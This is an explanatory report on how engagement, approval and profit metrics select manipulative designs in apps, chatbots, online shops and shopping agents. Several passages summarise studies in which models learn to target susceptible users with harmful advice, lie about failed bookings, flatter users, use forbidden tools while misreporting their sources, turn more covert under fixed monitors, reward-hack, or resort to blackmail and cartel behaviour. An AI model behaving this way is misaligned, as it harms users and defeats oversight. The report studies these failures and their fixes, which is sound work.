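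How many users feel trapped depends on how the question is asked. With money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred a campus without the app. When a survey simply asked about a world without it, the figures were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. The result for average value is also much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where $6 is close to zero. Students may also care more than older people about what their peers are doing. But the method doesn't produce regret about every popular app, since only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison.

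### Chatbots rewarded for approval

Users can react to each of a chatbot's replies, which gives more direct feedback than viewing time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. It tested three versions on real users.

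| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 once answered a greeting by ending the conversation.

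The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Training changed the tone of the other replies too, because the assistant can't predict which reply will get a heart.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts may not cause retention, since people who enjoy the assistant probably both give hearts and return. An assistant that keeps saying goodbye can also collect hearts while giving people less reason to continue, so more hearts need not mean better retention. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

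### Training that finds the susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when some users approve of answers that harm them. They trained Llama-3-8B over several rounds on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. Each round used conversations from the latest version of the model being trained.

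In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and who gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, it tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model had ordinary safety training and at first almost always behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging people to return to drugs and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

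Unsurprisingly, a model learns to give harmful answers if everyone rewards them. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible to harmful encouragement and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

The other 98% of users offer little protection, as a small example shows. Suppose every user gives +1 to the answer they like and −1 to the other. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging everyone averages −0.96, so a model that treated all users alike would learn to give sound advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart can average +1 by encouraging only the 2%, and the extra 0.04 per conversation comes entirely from the people it harms.

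The users' descriptions made the groups easy to distinguish by implying that some people were gullible or dependent on the therapist and others were independent. But the result held when the researchers removed the hints of gullibility. A seller might learn the same behavior from a mixture of wary and trusting customers.

One of the two kinds of safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on general safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The standard tests for flattery and toxicity also missed the targeting, because few of their conversations contained the cues that triggered it.

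The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. It often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and began to talk customers out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter was much worse at recognising. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

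When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Its training had not included this kind of reasoning. Someone checking the reasoning for an admission of manipulation would often have found a kind-sounding explanation instead.

The weakest part of the evidence is the simulated users. The researchers told them how to respond, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such advice, or how strongly. It does show that a developer can't dismiss the problem just because such users are rare. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

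### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in late April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

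Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI has not published a test with only the thumbs reward removed, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain.

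OpenAI's checks then failed to stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies, the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to seek. A model that learns to win ratings by flattery will score better on a test that counts ratings. OpenAI later said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

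### Companions judged by engagement

Meta goes further and makes engagement the explicit aim in improving the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are mainly for conversation and entertainment, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company improved them over 15 versions.

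Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta trained reward models on these choices, used the reward models to train the chat model, and tested each new version on real users for a week. It measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people interacted with the characters when they used them). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

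Version 12 was the exception. Depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed, even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, which had looked like unusually fast progress. The chat model had learned to write replies that got high scores from the reward model but didn't appeal to people, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

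Nie and colleagues also found why thumbs-up ratings encourage flattery. Users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a model that predicts ratings learns to score compliments highly. The team did not use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but did use them to help choose training examples, along with predictions of whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

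Many of the changes over the 15 versions sound like ordinary improvements. The characters refused harmless requests less often, lectured people less and followed their creators' instructions better. The ability to send pictures also raised breadth. People may have talked to the characters more because the characters had become better company.

But the share of replies rated positive in tone also rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users were better off or had wanted to spend more time this way. Role-play and romance are among the main uses, and a lonely person who talks until three in the morning adds more to conversation depth than one who has a good conversation and goes to bed.

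## Dark patterns and the tests that select them

Online shops run the same kind of test that Meta runs on its AI characters, but they usually count purchases or sign-ups instead of conversation. The winning version can be a dark pattern, an interface design that leads people to choices they would not make if they were well informed and unhurried.

### How a test can arrive at a misleading page

Suppose a shop offers a delivery membership for $10 a month at its checkout. The page has two equal buttons, "Join for $10 a month" and "No thanks". A designer proposes a version where the first button reads "Get free delivery" and the price appears in smaller type underneath. For two weeks, the shop shows each version to 100,000 randomly chosen shoppers and counts how many join. 3,000 shoppers join on the old page and 3,600 on the new one. The shop keeps the new page and will replace it only with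 a version that gets more shoppers to join.

If the extra 600 people did not realise they were joining, and take three months to notice the charges, together they lose $18,000. The test ends long before then, so its result leaves out this loss, the time they spend cancelling, and anything they later buy elsewhere because they feel cheated.

The designer may only have wanted the text to fit on a phone screen. A second designer might turn "No thanks" into a small grey link so that the page has one obvious next step, and a third might move the price to the bottom to reduce clutter. If each change raises sign-ups by 10%, the three together raise them by about a third. The shop then has a page that tricks people, although nobody intended to build one.

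Testing can increase the share of misleading designs even when designers propose few of them. Suppose designers test 24 honest ideas and 6 misleading ones, and a quarter of the honest ideas and two thirds of the misleading ones raise sign-ups. If the shop keeps only the ideas that raise sign-ups, it keeps six honest ones and four misleading ones. The misleading share doubles, from 20% of the ideas proposed to 40% of those customers see.

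### Four common types

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, looked for such designs with a program that shopped like a customer. It visited about 11,000 shopping websites, put products in the basket and went to the checkout, saving the text it met on the way. Software grouped similar phrases, and the researchers read through the groups. They sorted what they found into 15 types, including these:

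| Type | How it works | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charges | A fee appears only at the end of the purchase | ProFlowers added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" at the last step | 5 |
| Obstructed cancellation | Joining is easy and leaving is hard | Sportsman's Guide made members phone to cancel, and disclosed this only in its terms | 31 |
| False urgency | A deadline pushes buyers to hurry but is not real | JustFab's offer was still available after its 60-minute timer ran out | 157 countdown timers |
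| Preselected options | The shop makes a choice that the buyer has to undo | Cellular Outfitter added items such as a USB charger through boxes it had already ticked | 7 shops that added items to baskets |

The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of those they visited. The most common type was a message that stock was low, with 632 cases. Some of these messages were true, so the researchers returned to the sites every four hours for five days to find false ones. On 16 sites the stock figure fell on a fixed schedule, and on another the page generated a random number each time it loaded.

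The true share of sites with dark patterns is probably higher than 11.1%. The program read only text, so it could miss a choice that a site hid with colour or layout. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout only 66 times, which may be one reason it found so few charges that appear at the last step. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Di Geronimo and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps in 2020. The gap between 11% and 95% may come as much from the methods as from any difference between apps and websites.

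More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns. That would fit with large firms running more tests, but the crawl recorded only finished pages, so it cannot show how a site arrived at its design. Some shops bought their dark patterns from other companies. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 such suppliers, and eight of the 17 sites with false stock figures used code from such suppliers. A shop can therefore get a misleading page by copying successful competitors, as Alchian's firms did, without running its own tests.

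### What the designs earn

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) told a representative sample of American adults that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, then randomly varied what each person had to do to decline it. Compared with people who could decline easily, those who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to decline worked especially well, and the price of the plan made little difference.

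The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards. Survey respondents may still click through more carelessly than people shopping for something they want.

An experiment at StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, avoids that problem. Since January 2014, StubHub had shown full prices from the start. For about ten days in August 2015, it showed half of its American visitors prices without its fees of roughly 15%, which it added at the checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that the visitors who saw the fees only at the checkout spent about 21% more than the others and were 14% more likely to buy at least one ticket. Those who bought also chose more expensive seats.

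Someone willing to pay $100 in total might pick a ticket listed at $100 and discover at the checkout that it costs $115. They could go back and choose one listed at $87, but fewer than a quarter of the visitors who first saw the fees at the checkout went back, and many gave up. Among people who reached the last step, 19% of these visitors completed the purchase, compared with 33% of those who had seen the full price all along. StubHub still sold more by showing the fees late, because many more people got as far as choosing a ticket. On 1 September it switched the whole site to showing fees at the checkout.

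The experiment measures StubHub's gain better than the buyers' loss. Some people in the full-price group may have left for a rival whose tickets looked cheaper only because it also added fees late, as Ticketmaster did. Those sales would have moved between sites without increasing total purchases. Buyers who paid more for better seats presumably enjoyed them, though not enough to justify the extra cost.

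Hiding a fee until checkout does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 34,000 customers in which a German cinema chain hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. A possible reason is that somebody who has already chosen a film has less to compare than somebody looking through hundreds of seats at different prices. A chain that got this result would have no commercial reason to keep the surcharge hidden.

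### Amazon's tests of a clearer page

The most detailed public account of a firm deciding whether to drop such a design comes from a lawsuit over Amazon Prime, a subscription for faster delivery, video and other benefits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes many internal documents, but the FTC selected them, and most of the important figures are blacked out in the public version.

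According to the complaint, shoppers at checkout saw a large orange button with words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime that became a $14.99-a-month subscription unless they cancelled. To decline, they had to find a less noticeable link. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six, over four pages, through a process that Amazon named Iliad after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented.

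In 2018, an Amazon team tried replacing the words on the button with "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and making the price easier to see. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project. The FTC alleges that Amazon tried clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and managers had the changes undone.

Amazon assessed its Prime division by subscriber numbers and a separate design group partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. When the two met in September 2018, each argued for the result that would improve its own score. The following year, a senior executive told the Prime division to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups". That condition ruled out any real solution, because preventing accidental sign-ups reduces total sign-ups.

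In a 2020 memo, Amazon staff called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments used sign-ups on the existing, confusing page as the baseline. A clearer page would therefore score worse for losing the sign-ups that came from confusion. The staff proposed considering the effect on members' trust and on the brand instead. Amazon also had data it could have used for a better measure, such as how many people entered Iliad, failed to cancel and then used no Prime service for a month.

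The FTC alleges that Amazon had known since at least 2016 that parts of the page tricked people. The complaint does not settle whether anyone meant to trick people when they first designed the page, and the tests better explain why the design lasted than where it came from. One executive defended it by telling designers that people who became members, even unknowingly, would see what a great programme it was and stay. Some probably did, and their loss was smaller.

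In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. According to the FTC, this included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 per person, less than three monthly payments. In the *Stipulated Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the court had already found that the company took customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms.

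Because the figures are blacked out, nobody outside the case can calculate what the design earned, but the break-even point can be estimated. Iliad ran for about seven years, from 2016 to April 2023, so the $2.5 billion settlement works out to roughly $360 million a year. Prime's subscription fees come to $25 billion a year, according to the complaint. If unwanted subscriptions brought in more than about 1.4% of that, Amazon profited from them even after the settlement, leaving aside its legal costs and any customers it lost.

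### How long customers take to punish it

Such designs can last for years, though the risk to a company's reputation should discourage them if customers notice the problem and have somewhere better to go. Amazon changed Iliad after seven years, under pressure from the FTC. StubHub was still hiding fees nine years after its experiment, according to a lawsuit that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., filed in August 2024. The lawsuit is described by Deceptive Patterns, a website that documents such designs.

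StubHub's data show little sign of a backlash. People who had visited the site at least ten times before still spent 15% more when fees were shown late, so experience protected them only slightly. Over the next year, buyers who had been shown the fees late were 3.3% less likely to stop using StubHub than buyers who had been shown full prices from the start. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure, partly because buyers also learned that StubHub delivered their tickets.

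A bigger problem with using these results to dismiss the loss of trust is that StubHub showed late fees to everyone from 1 September, so the two groups saw different prices for only about ten days in August. If late fees slowly drove people away over the following year, both groups would have shrunk. To detect that, StubHub would have had to keep showing some visitors full prices upfront for much longer, as in Facebook's two-year test of removing quality checks.

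Customers are also less likely to punish a mild design. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment provoked less anger than the aggressive ones, yet they still more than doubled enrolment. A firm that counted complaints as well as sign-ups might drop its crudest designs and keep the subtler ones. People who never notice a charge also won't complain about it. According to an Amazon memo, customers who signed up without knowing it could go through several billing cycles without using the benefits.

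### Chatbots that favour their makers

Dark patterns can appear in a chatbot's replies as well as in buttons. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative reply and sent them to 14 models released between 2022 and 2024. Three language models judged the replies and found manipulation in 48% of them on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

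That average combines very different behaviours. The most frequent, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text that the user had asked the model to summarise or rephrase. This may often be bad summarising, and it earns the developer nothing. Two other categories have a clearer commercial motive. Models encouraged a sense of friendship that could keep users coming back in 77% of the relevant replies, and made their own developer or its products look better than competitors in 29%. GPT-4 favoured its developer in 64% of the relevant replies, and Mistral 7B in only 1%.

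The test by Kran and colleagues examined only replies, so it cannot establish their conclusion that companies explicitly designed some of these models to favour their own products. A model might praise its developer because much of the text it learned from does. The prompts were also adversarial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, and none of the results show that training on sales or engagement produced the behaviour. Gemini, one of the three judges, was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models promoting Google.

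### Selling to a customer's AI agent

Software that shops on a person's behalf has weaknesses of its own, although it could in principle ignore a countdown timer and read the renewal terms. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents strongly favoured products in certain positions on the page, and that the favoured positions differed between models. In one of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

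Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what might happen if platforms and sellers learned from such habits. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. They choose how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent position. The platform chooses how far those bids determine the ranking and which products get a recommendation badge. The sellers and the platform learn by Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as in the pricing experiments. The shopping agent is a fixed formula that gives extra points for position, badges and optimised descriptions. Affonso based the formula on measurements of real models but did not use a live one.

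| Who learns | Average consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, buyers gained, because optimised descriptions work best near the top of the list, where a platform that ranks by quality puts the best products. In a test with fixed rankings, the sellers' learning harmed buyers only when bids alone decided the order. Of these studies, this one comes closest to an unintended manipulative design, because neither side communicated with the other or intended to exploit the agent.

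Affonso emphasises that the joint harm is more than double the sum of the two separate effects (17.4%). But the platform-only figure in that sum is hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid, and the sellers never bid when only the platform learns. Every ranking earned it nothing, so profit cannot have taught it to harm buyers in that condition. Comparing sellers learning alone with both sides learning avoids this problem.

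The simulated agent is also very bad at choosing products. According to its formula, an agent with all its biases removed would choose the best of the six products about 17% of the time, almost the same as picking at random. Its buyer would get an average surplus of about 0.14, less than in the market where both sides exploit the biases. Buyers did well in the first row of the table because the platform put good products where the agent was inclined to look. When Affonso tripled the weight that the agent gave to quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

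Real agents also change with each new model, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. That would force sellers to keep learning, but it would also let users compare agents and switch. Affonso's buyers have no such option and buy one of the six products in every round, however bad the last purchase was, so the platform never loses a customer.

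## Changing the reward

Affonso's simulated platform lost no reward when a buyer got a bad product, so it had no incentive to recommend a better one. Developers can add a penalty for bad products to the reward, but they then have to measure how badly buyers are served, and the agent will learn to improve that score whether or not doing so helps anyone.

### Waiting for the outcome

One option is to calculate the reward later, once returns are known. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) describes a test on millions of shoppers in 25 markets, in which an online shop compared two ranking systems by revenue after returns. Subtracting returns from an agent's reward in the same way would narrow the gap between what buyers expect and what they get, as in the earlier example of the $10 product.

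But an agent can reduce refunds either by selling things people want to keep or by making refunds hard to get. If the same agent writes the pitch and answers the refund requests, the corrected reward would reinforce both, including the kind of invented policies that some of Andon Labs' vending agents used to turn customers away. The firm therefore has to give refund decisions to someone whose reward doesn't depend on them. Rewarding retention has a similar weakness, since a firm can keep subscribers by making it hard to leave, as Amazon did with its Iliad process.

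Waiting for long-term results also slows learning. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that uses early signals to estimate how many minutes people will spend on a show over 60 days. In a live test, it shifted recommendations towards new shows that later kept their audience. This addresses the delay, but the recommender is still rewarded for the time people spend.

Ratings can also come too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of three products and their features. The simulated customers had to ask about the features because they could not see them. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings while the purchases got worse. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three were 8K, when none were.

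Liang and colleagues then had another language model simulate the purchase and show the customer how it turned out before asking for the rating. They gave 200 people a requirement to shop for and tested assistants trained in each way on them. True utility in the table is 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product.

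| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A firm that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant.

Simulated outcomes can work as a reward because the assistant can't improve them by talking up a product. The assistant can still exploit whatever the simulator leaves out. If the simulator includes a television's resolution but not its lifespan, the assistant isn't penalized for false claims about lifespan. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so their ratings could not show that an assistant had put them off a good purchase. The purchases were also hypothetical and the assistants'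 replies were prewritten, so the size of the improvement is a weak guide to real shopping.

### A price on detected harm

Refunds and ratings come from customers. To include harm to other people, or harm that customers never notice, a firm can subtract it directly:

reward = profit − λ × detected harm.

The weight λ sets how much a dollar of detected harm counts against a dollar of profit. The firm needs a way to detect harm and put a dollar value on it. The agent can raise its reward by causing less harm or by causing harm that is harder to detect.

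Suppose the seller of the $10 product can choose among four pitches. The honest pitch sells to 30 of 100 visitors. The other three also mislead ten, eight or five people, who each lose $6. A checker catches the subtler pitches less often.

| Pitch | Profit | Misled buyers' loss | Chance of detection | Average reward, λ = 1 | Average reward, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $120 | $0 | – | $120.00 | $120.00 |
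| Blatant exaggeration | $160 | $60 | 90% | $106.00 | −$56.00 |
| Subtle exaggeration | $152 | $48 | 20% | $142.40 | $113.60 |
| Well-hidden exaggeration | $140 | $30 | 5% | $138.50 | $134.00 |

Without a penalty, the agent learns the blatant version. With a penalty weight of 1 it learns the subtle version, and with a weight of 4 it learns the well-hidden one. The penalty reduces the buyers' loss from $60 to $30. But the firm's checker would now report an average loss of only $1.50, so managers who relied on it would think the problem had almost gone.

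Honesty earns more than a deception with gain g, harm h and detection probability d only if the weight λ is greater than g/(dh). For the well-hidden pitch, that is 20/(0.05 × 30), or about 13.3. But if the checker also mistakenly flags 2% of honest pitches and assumes $60 of harm each time, then at a weight of 14 the honest pitch earns $103.20 and the well-hidden exaggeration earns $119. Raising the weight to 67 puts honesty ahead again, but reduces its reward to $39.60. The agent would then earn more from a pitch too vague for anyone to check, even if that pitch sold to only 20 people and earned $80.

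### A limit instead of a price

An agent that is penalized for harm will still cause as much of it as is profitable. For example, a delivery agent that loses $1 of reward per unit of pollution will make any delivery that earns more than $1 for each unit it emits. A hard limit of 100 units prevents the agent from polluting more than that, however profitable it would be, but gives it no reason to pollute less. A penalty therefore suits harm that the firm can value and is willing to trade against other things. If the firm would not accept the harm at any profit, a limit is more suitable.

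A common way to train an agent to respect a limit is to adjust the weight λ during training, raising it while average detected harm is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. This controls only the average, so it can allow a practice that costs one customer in a thousand $1,000, which averages $1 per customer. To rule out individual cases, the firm has to block the action, for example with software that stops any pitch naming a material that isn't in the product description. Such a block works every time, but only against harms that somebody thought of beforehand. It may also push the agent towards other harms, as Williams and colleagues' filter did in the booking task.

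### Paying for honesty

Some researchers treat honesty as a separate objective alongside task success. They have to establish what the agent said and what it did or knew. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that earlier methods tracked what a listener believed about a fixed list of facts, which doesn't carry over well to open conversation.

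Their own method adds two models to the training. A monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions, including those the user never sees, and flags specific suspected deceptions, quoting the record as evidence. A verifier then checks that the quotations appear in the record and support the claim. The agent loses reward when the verifier accepts a claim, and the monitor loses reward for a false one. The monitor keeps learning during training, so it can adapt to new kinds of deception.

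In one experiment, agents answered factual questions and had a tool that could look up the correct answers, but they were forbidden to use it. Ordinary training for correct answers raised the use of that tool from less than 1% to almost 100% in all three models tested. After further training with the adapting monitor, the agents stopped using the tool and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly, compared with 16% to 33% before any training.

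Fixed monitors did worse, and in some cases they made the agents more secretive. Under one monitor, Qwen3-4B still used the forbidden tool 99.7% of the time, and it passed off 24% of its answers as the result of an ordinary search, up from 7% under ordinary training. The same monitor made such false reports less common in the other two models.

False accusations also mattered in the experiment. When Li and colleagues removed the check on quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's unfounded accusations. The system still caught 97.5% of the deception, but the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time, presumably because honesty no longer protected it from the penalty.

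In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that corrections select for more covert deception, and that removing deception would damage a model's intelligence. The results with fixed monitors partly support the first claim. Some agents became more honest and better at the task at the same time, which is some evidence against the second claim, although these were small models with at most eight billion parameters.

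A forbidden tool is also easier to catch than a false sales claim. Using the tool leaves an entry in the record, but a monitor could catch a false claim that a watch case is silicone only if the record included the product's specifications. An agent could also satisfy an honesty measure by making true but misleading statements or by not mentioning a fault. The penalty could count only statements the model knew were false, which KnownLieBench checks by questioning the model beforehand, but training might then teach the model to claim not to know the facts. Another approach rewards the agent separately for confessing, but this works only if the agent recognises what it did as deception.

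### Asking people what they want

On social media, what people click on differs from what they would choose on reflection, which platforms can try to measure by asking them. Milli and colleagues took about twenty tweets that each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten the participant most wanted to see. These feeds contained less anger, less partisan content and less hostility towards the other side than the feeds ranked by Twitter. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults put together themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did.

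Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one recommender to predict which news article a person actually wanted to read, and another to predict which one the person would ideally want to read. When the two recommended different articles, fewer people chose to read the second recommender's article (40%, compared with 52% for the first). People enjoyed the second recommender's articles less but felt better off for having read them. They also said they would pay 19% more per month for that service and were slightly more likely to use it again.

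A platform that earns money each time someone opens an article would need 30% more visits to make up for the lost clicks. We can't tell from the study whether people would visit that much more often, because each participant received only one recommendation and nobody paid anything.

Tests on real platforms have found much smaller losses, and sometimes gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes adding answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to the training of the ranking system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose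 by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. A week is short, though, and the losses from removing Facebook's quality checks were still not visible after a month.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea for longer. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It used five alternative rankings, which favoured, for example, constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Dislike of the other party relative to one's own fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so the rankings didn't reduce polarisation simply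 by giving people more of what they liked.

Surveys provide few answers to train on. Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of views and gets an answer less than 2% of the time, which is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The ranking system has to predict the rest, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with people's real answers. A system trained on such predictions can learn to pick videos that the predictor overrates.

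The result also depends on which users the platform asks and how it words the question. Kuaishou shows its question only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave in disgust after two seconds never answer it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. A platform under pressure to show that its users are satisfied could improve its figures by changing the question.

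### Lessons that spread beyond the task

Correcting the reward in one task may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* that models which learned to cheat on coding tests also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

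*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The model was given 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the way to pass was to cheat, and hints about how to do it. By the end of training it cheated almost every time. It also did worse on tests of unrelated conduct, including one in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

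The remedy in both studies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had not learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit, so the remedy may not work for every model. They also tried to prepare the model with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that had not seen them.

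For a firm that trains on profit, this remedy would at best keep the misconduct from spreading to other behavior. A sales agent told during training that exaggeration is fine would still exaggerate to customers. These experiments also rewarded passing coding tests, so they can't show that an agent rewarded for misleading shoppers would go on to frame a colleague.

Training can also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from resorting to blackmail, sabotage or framing people in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for the conduct, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma, reduced it to about 1%, as did the largest set of dilemmas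 resembling the test. The smaller set also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test could bring the measured rate close to zero without making the model behave as well in unfamiliar situations. A developer who relied on the test would then overestimate the improvement.

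The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour rather than profit. Kutasov and colleagues state that they do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and their tests cover a limited range of misconduct. Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, which lied to suppliers and organised a cartel when Andon Labs told it to maximise its bank balance.

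### When a correction costs sales

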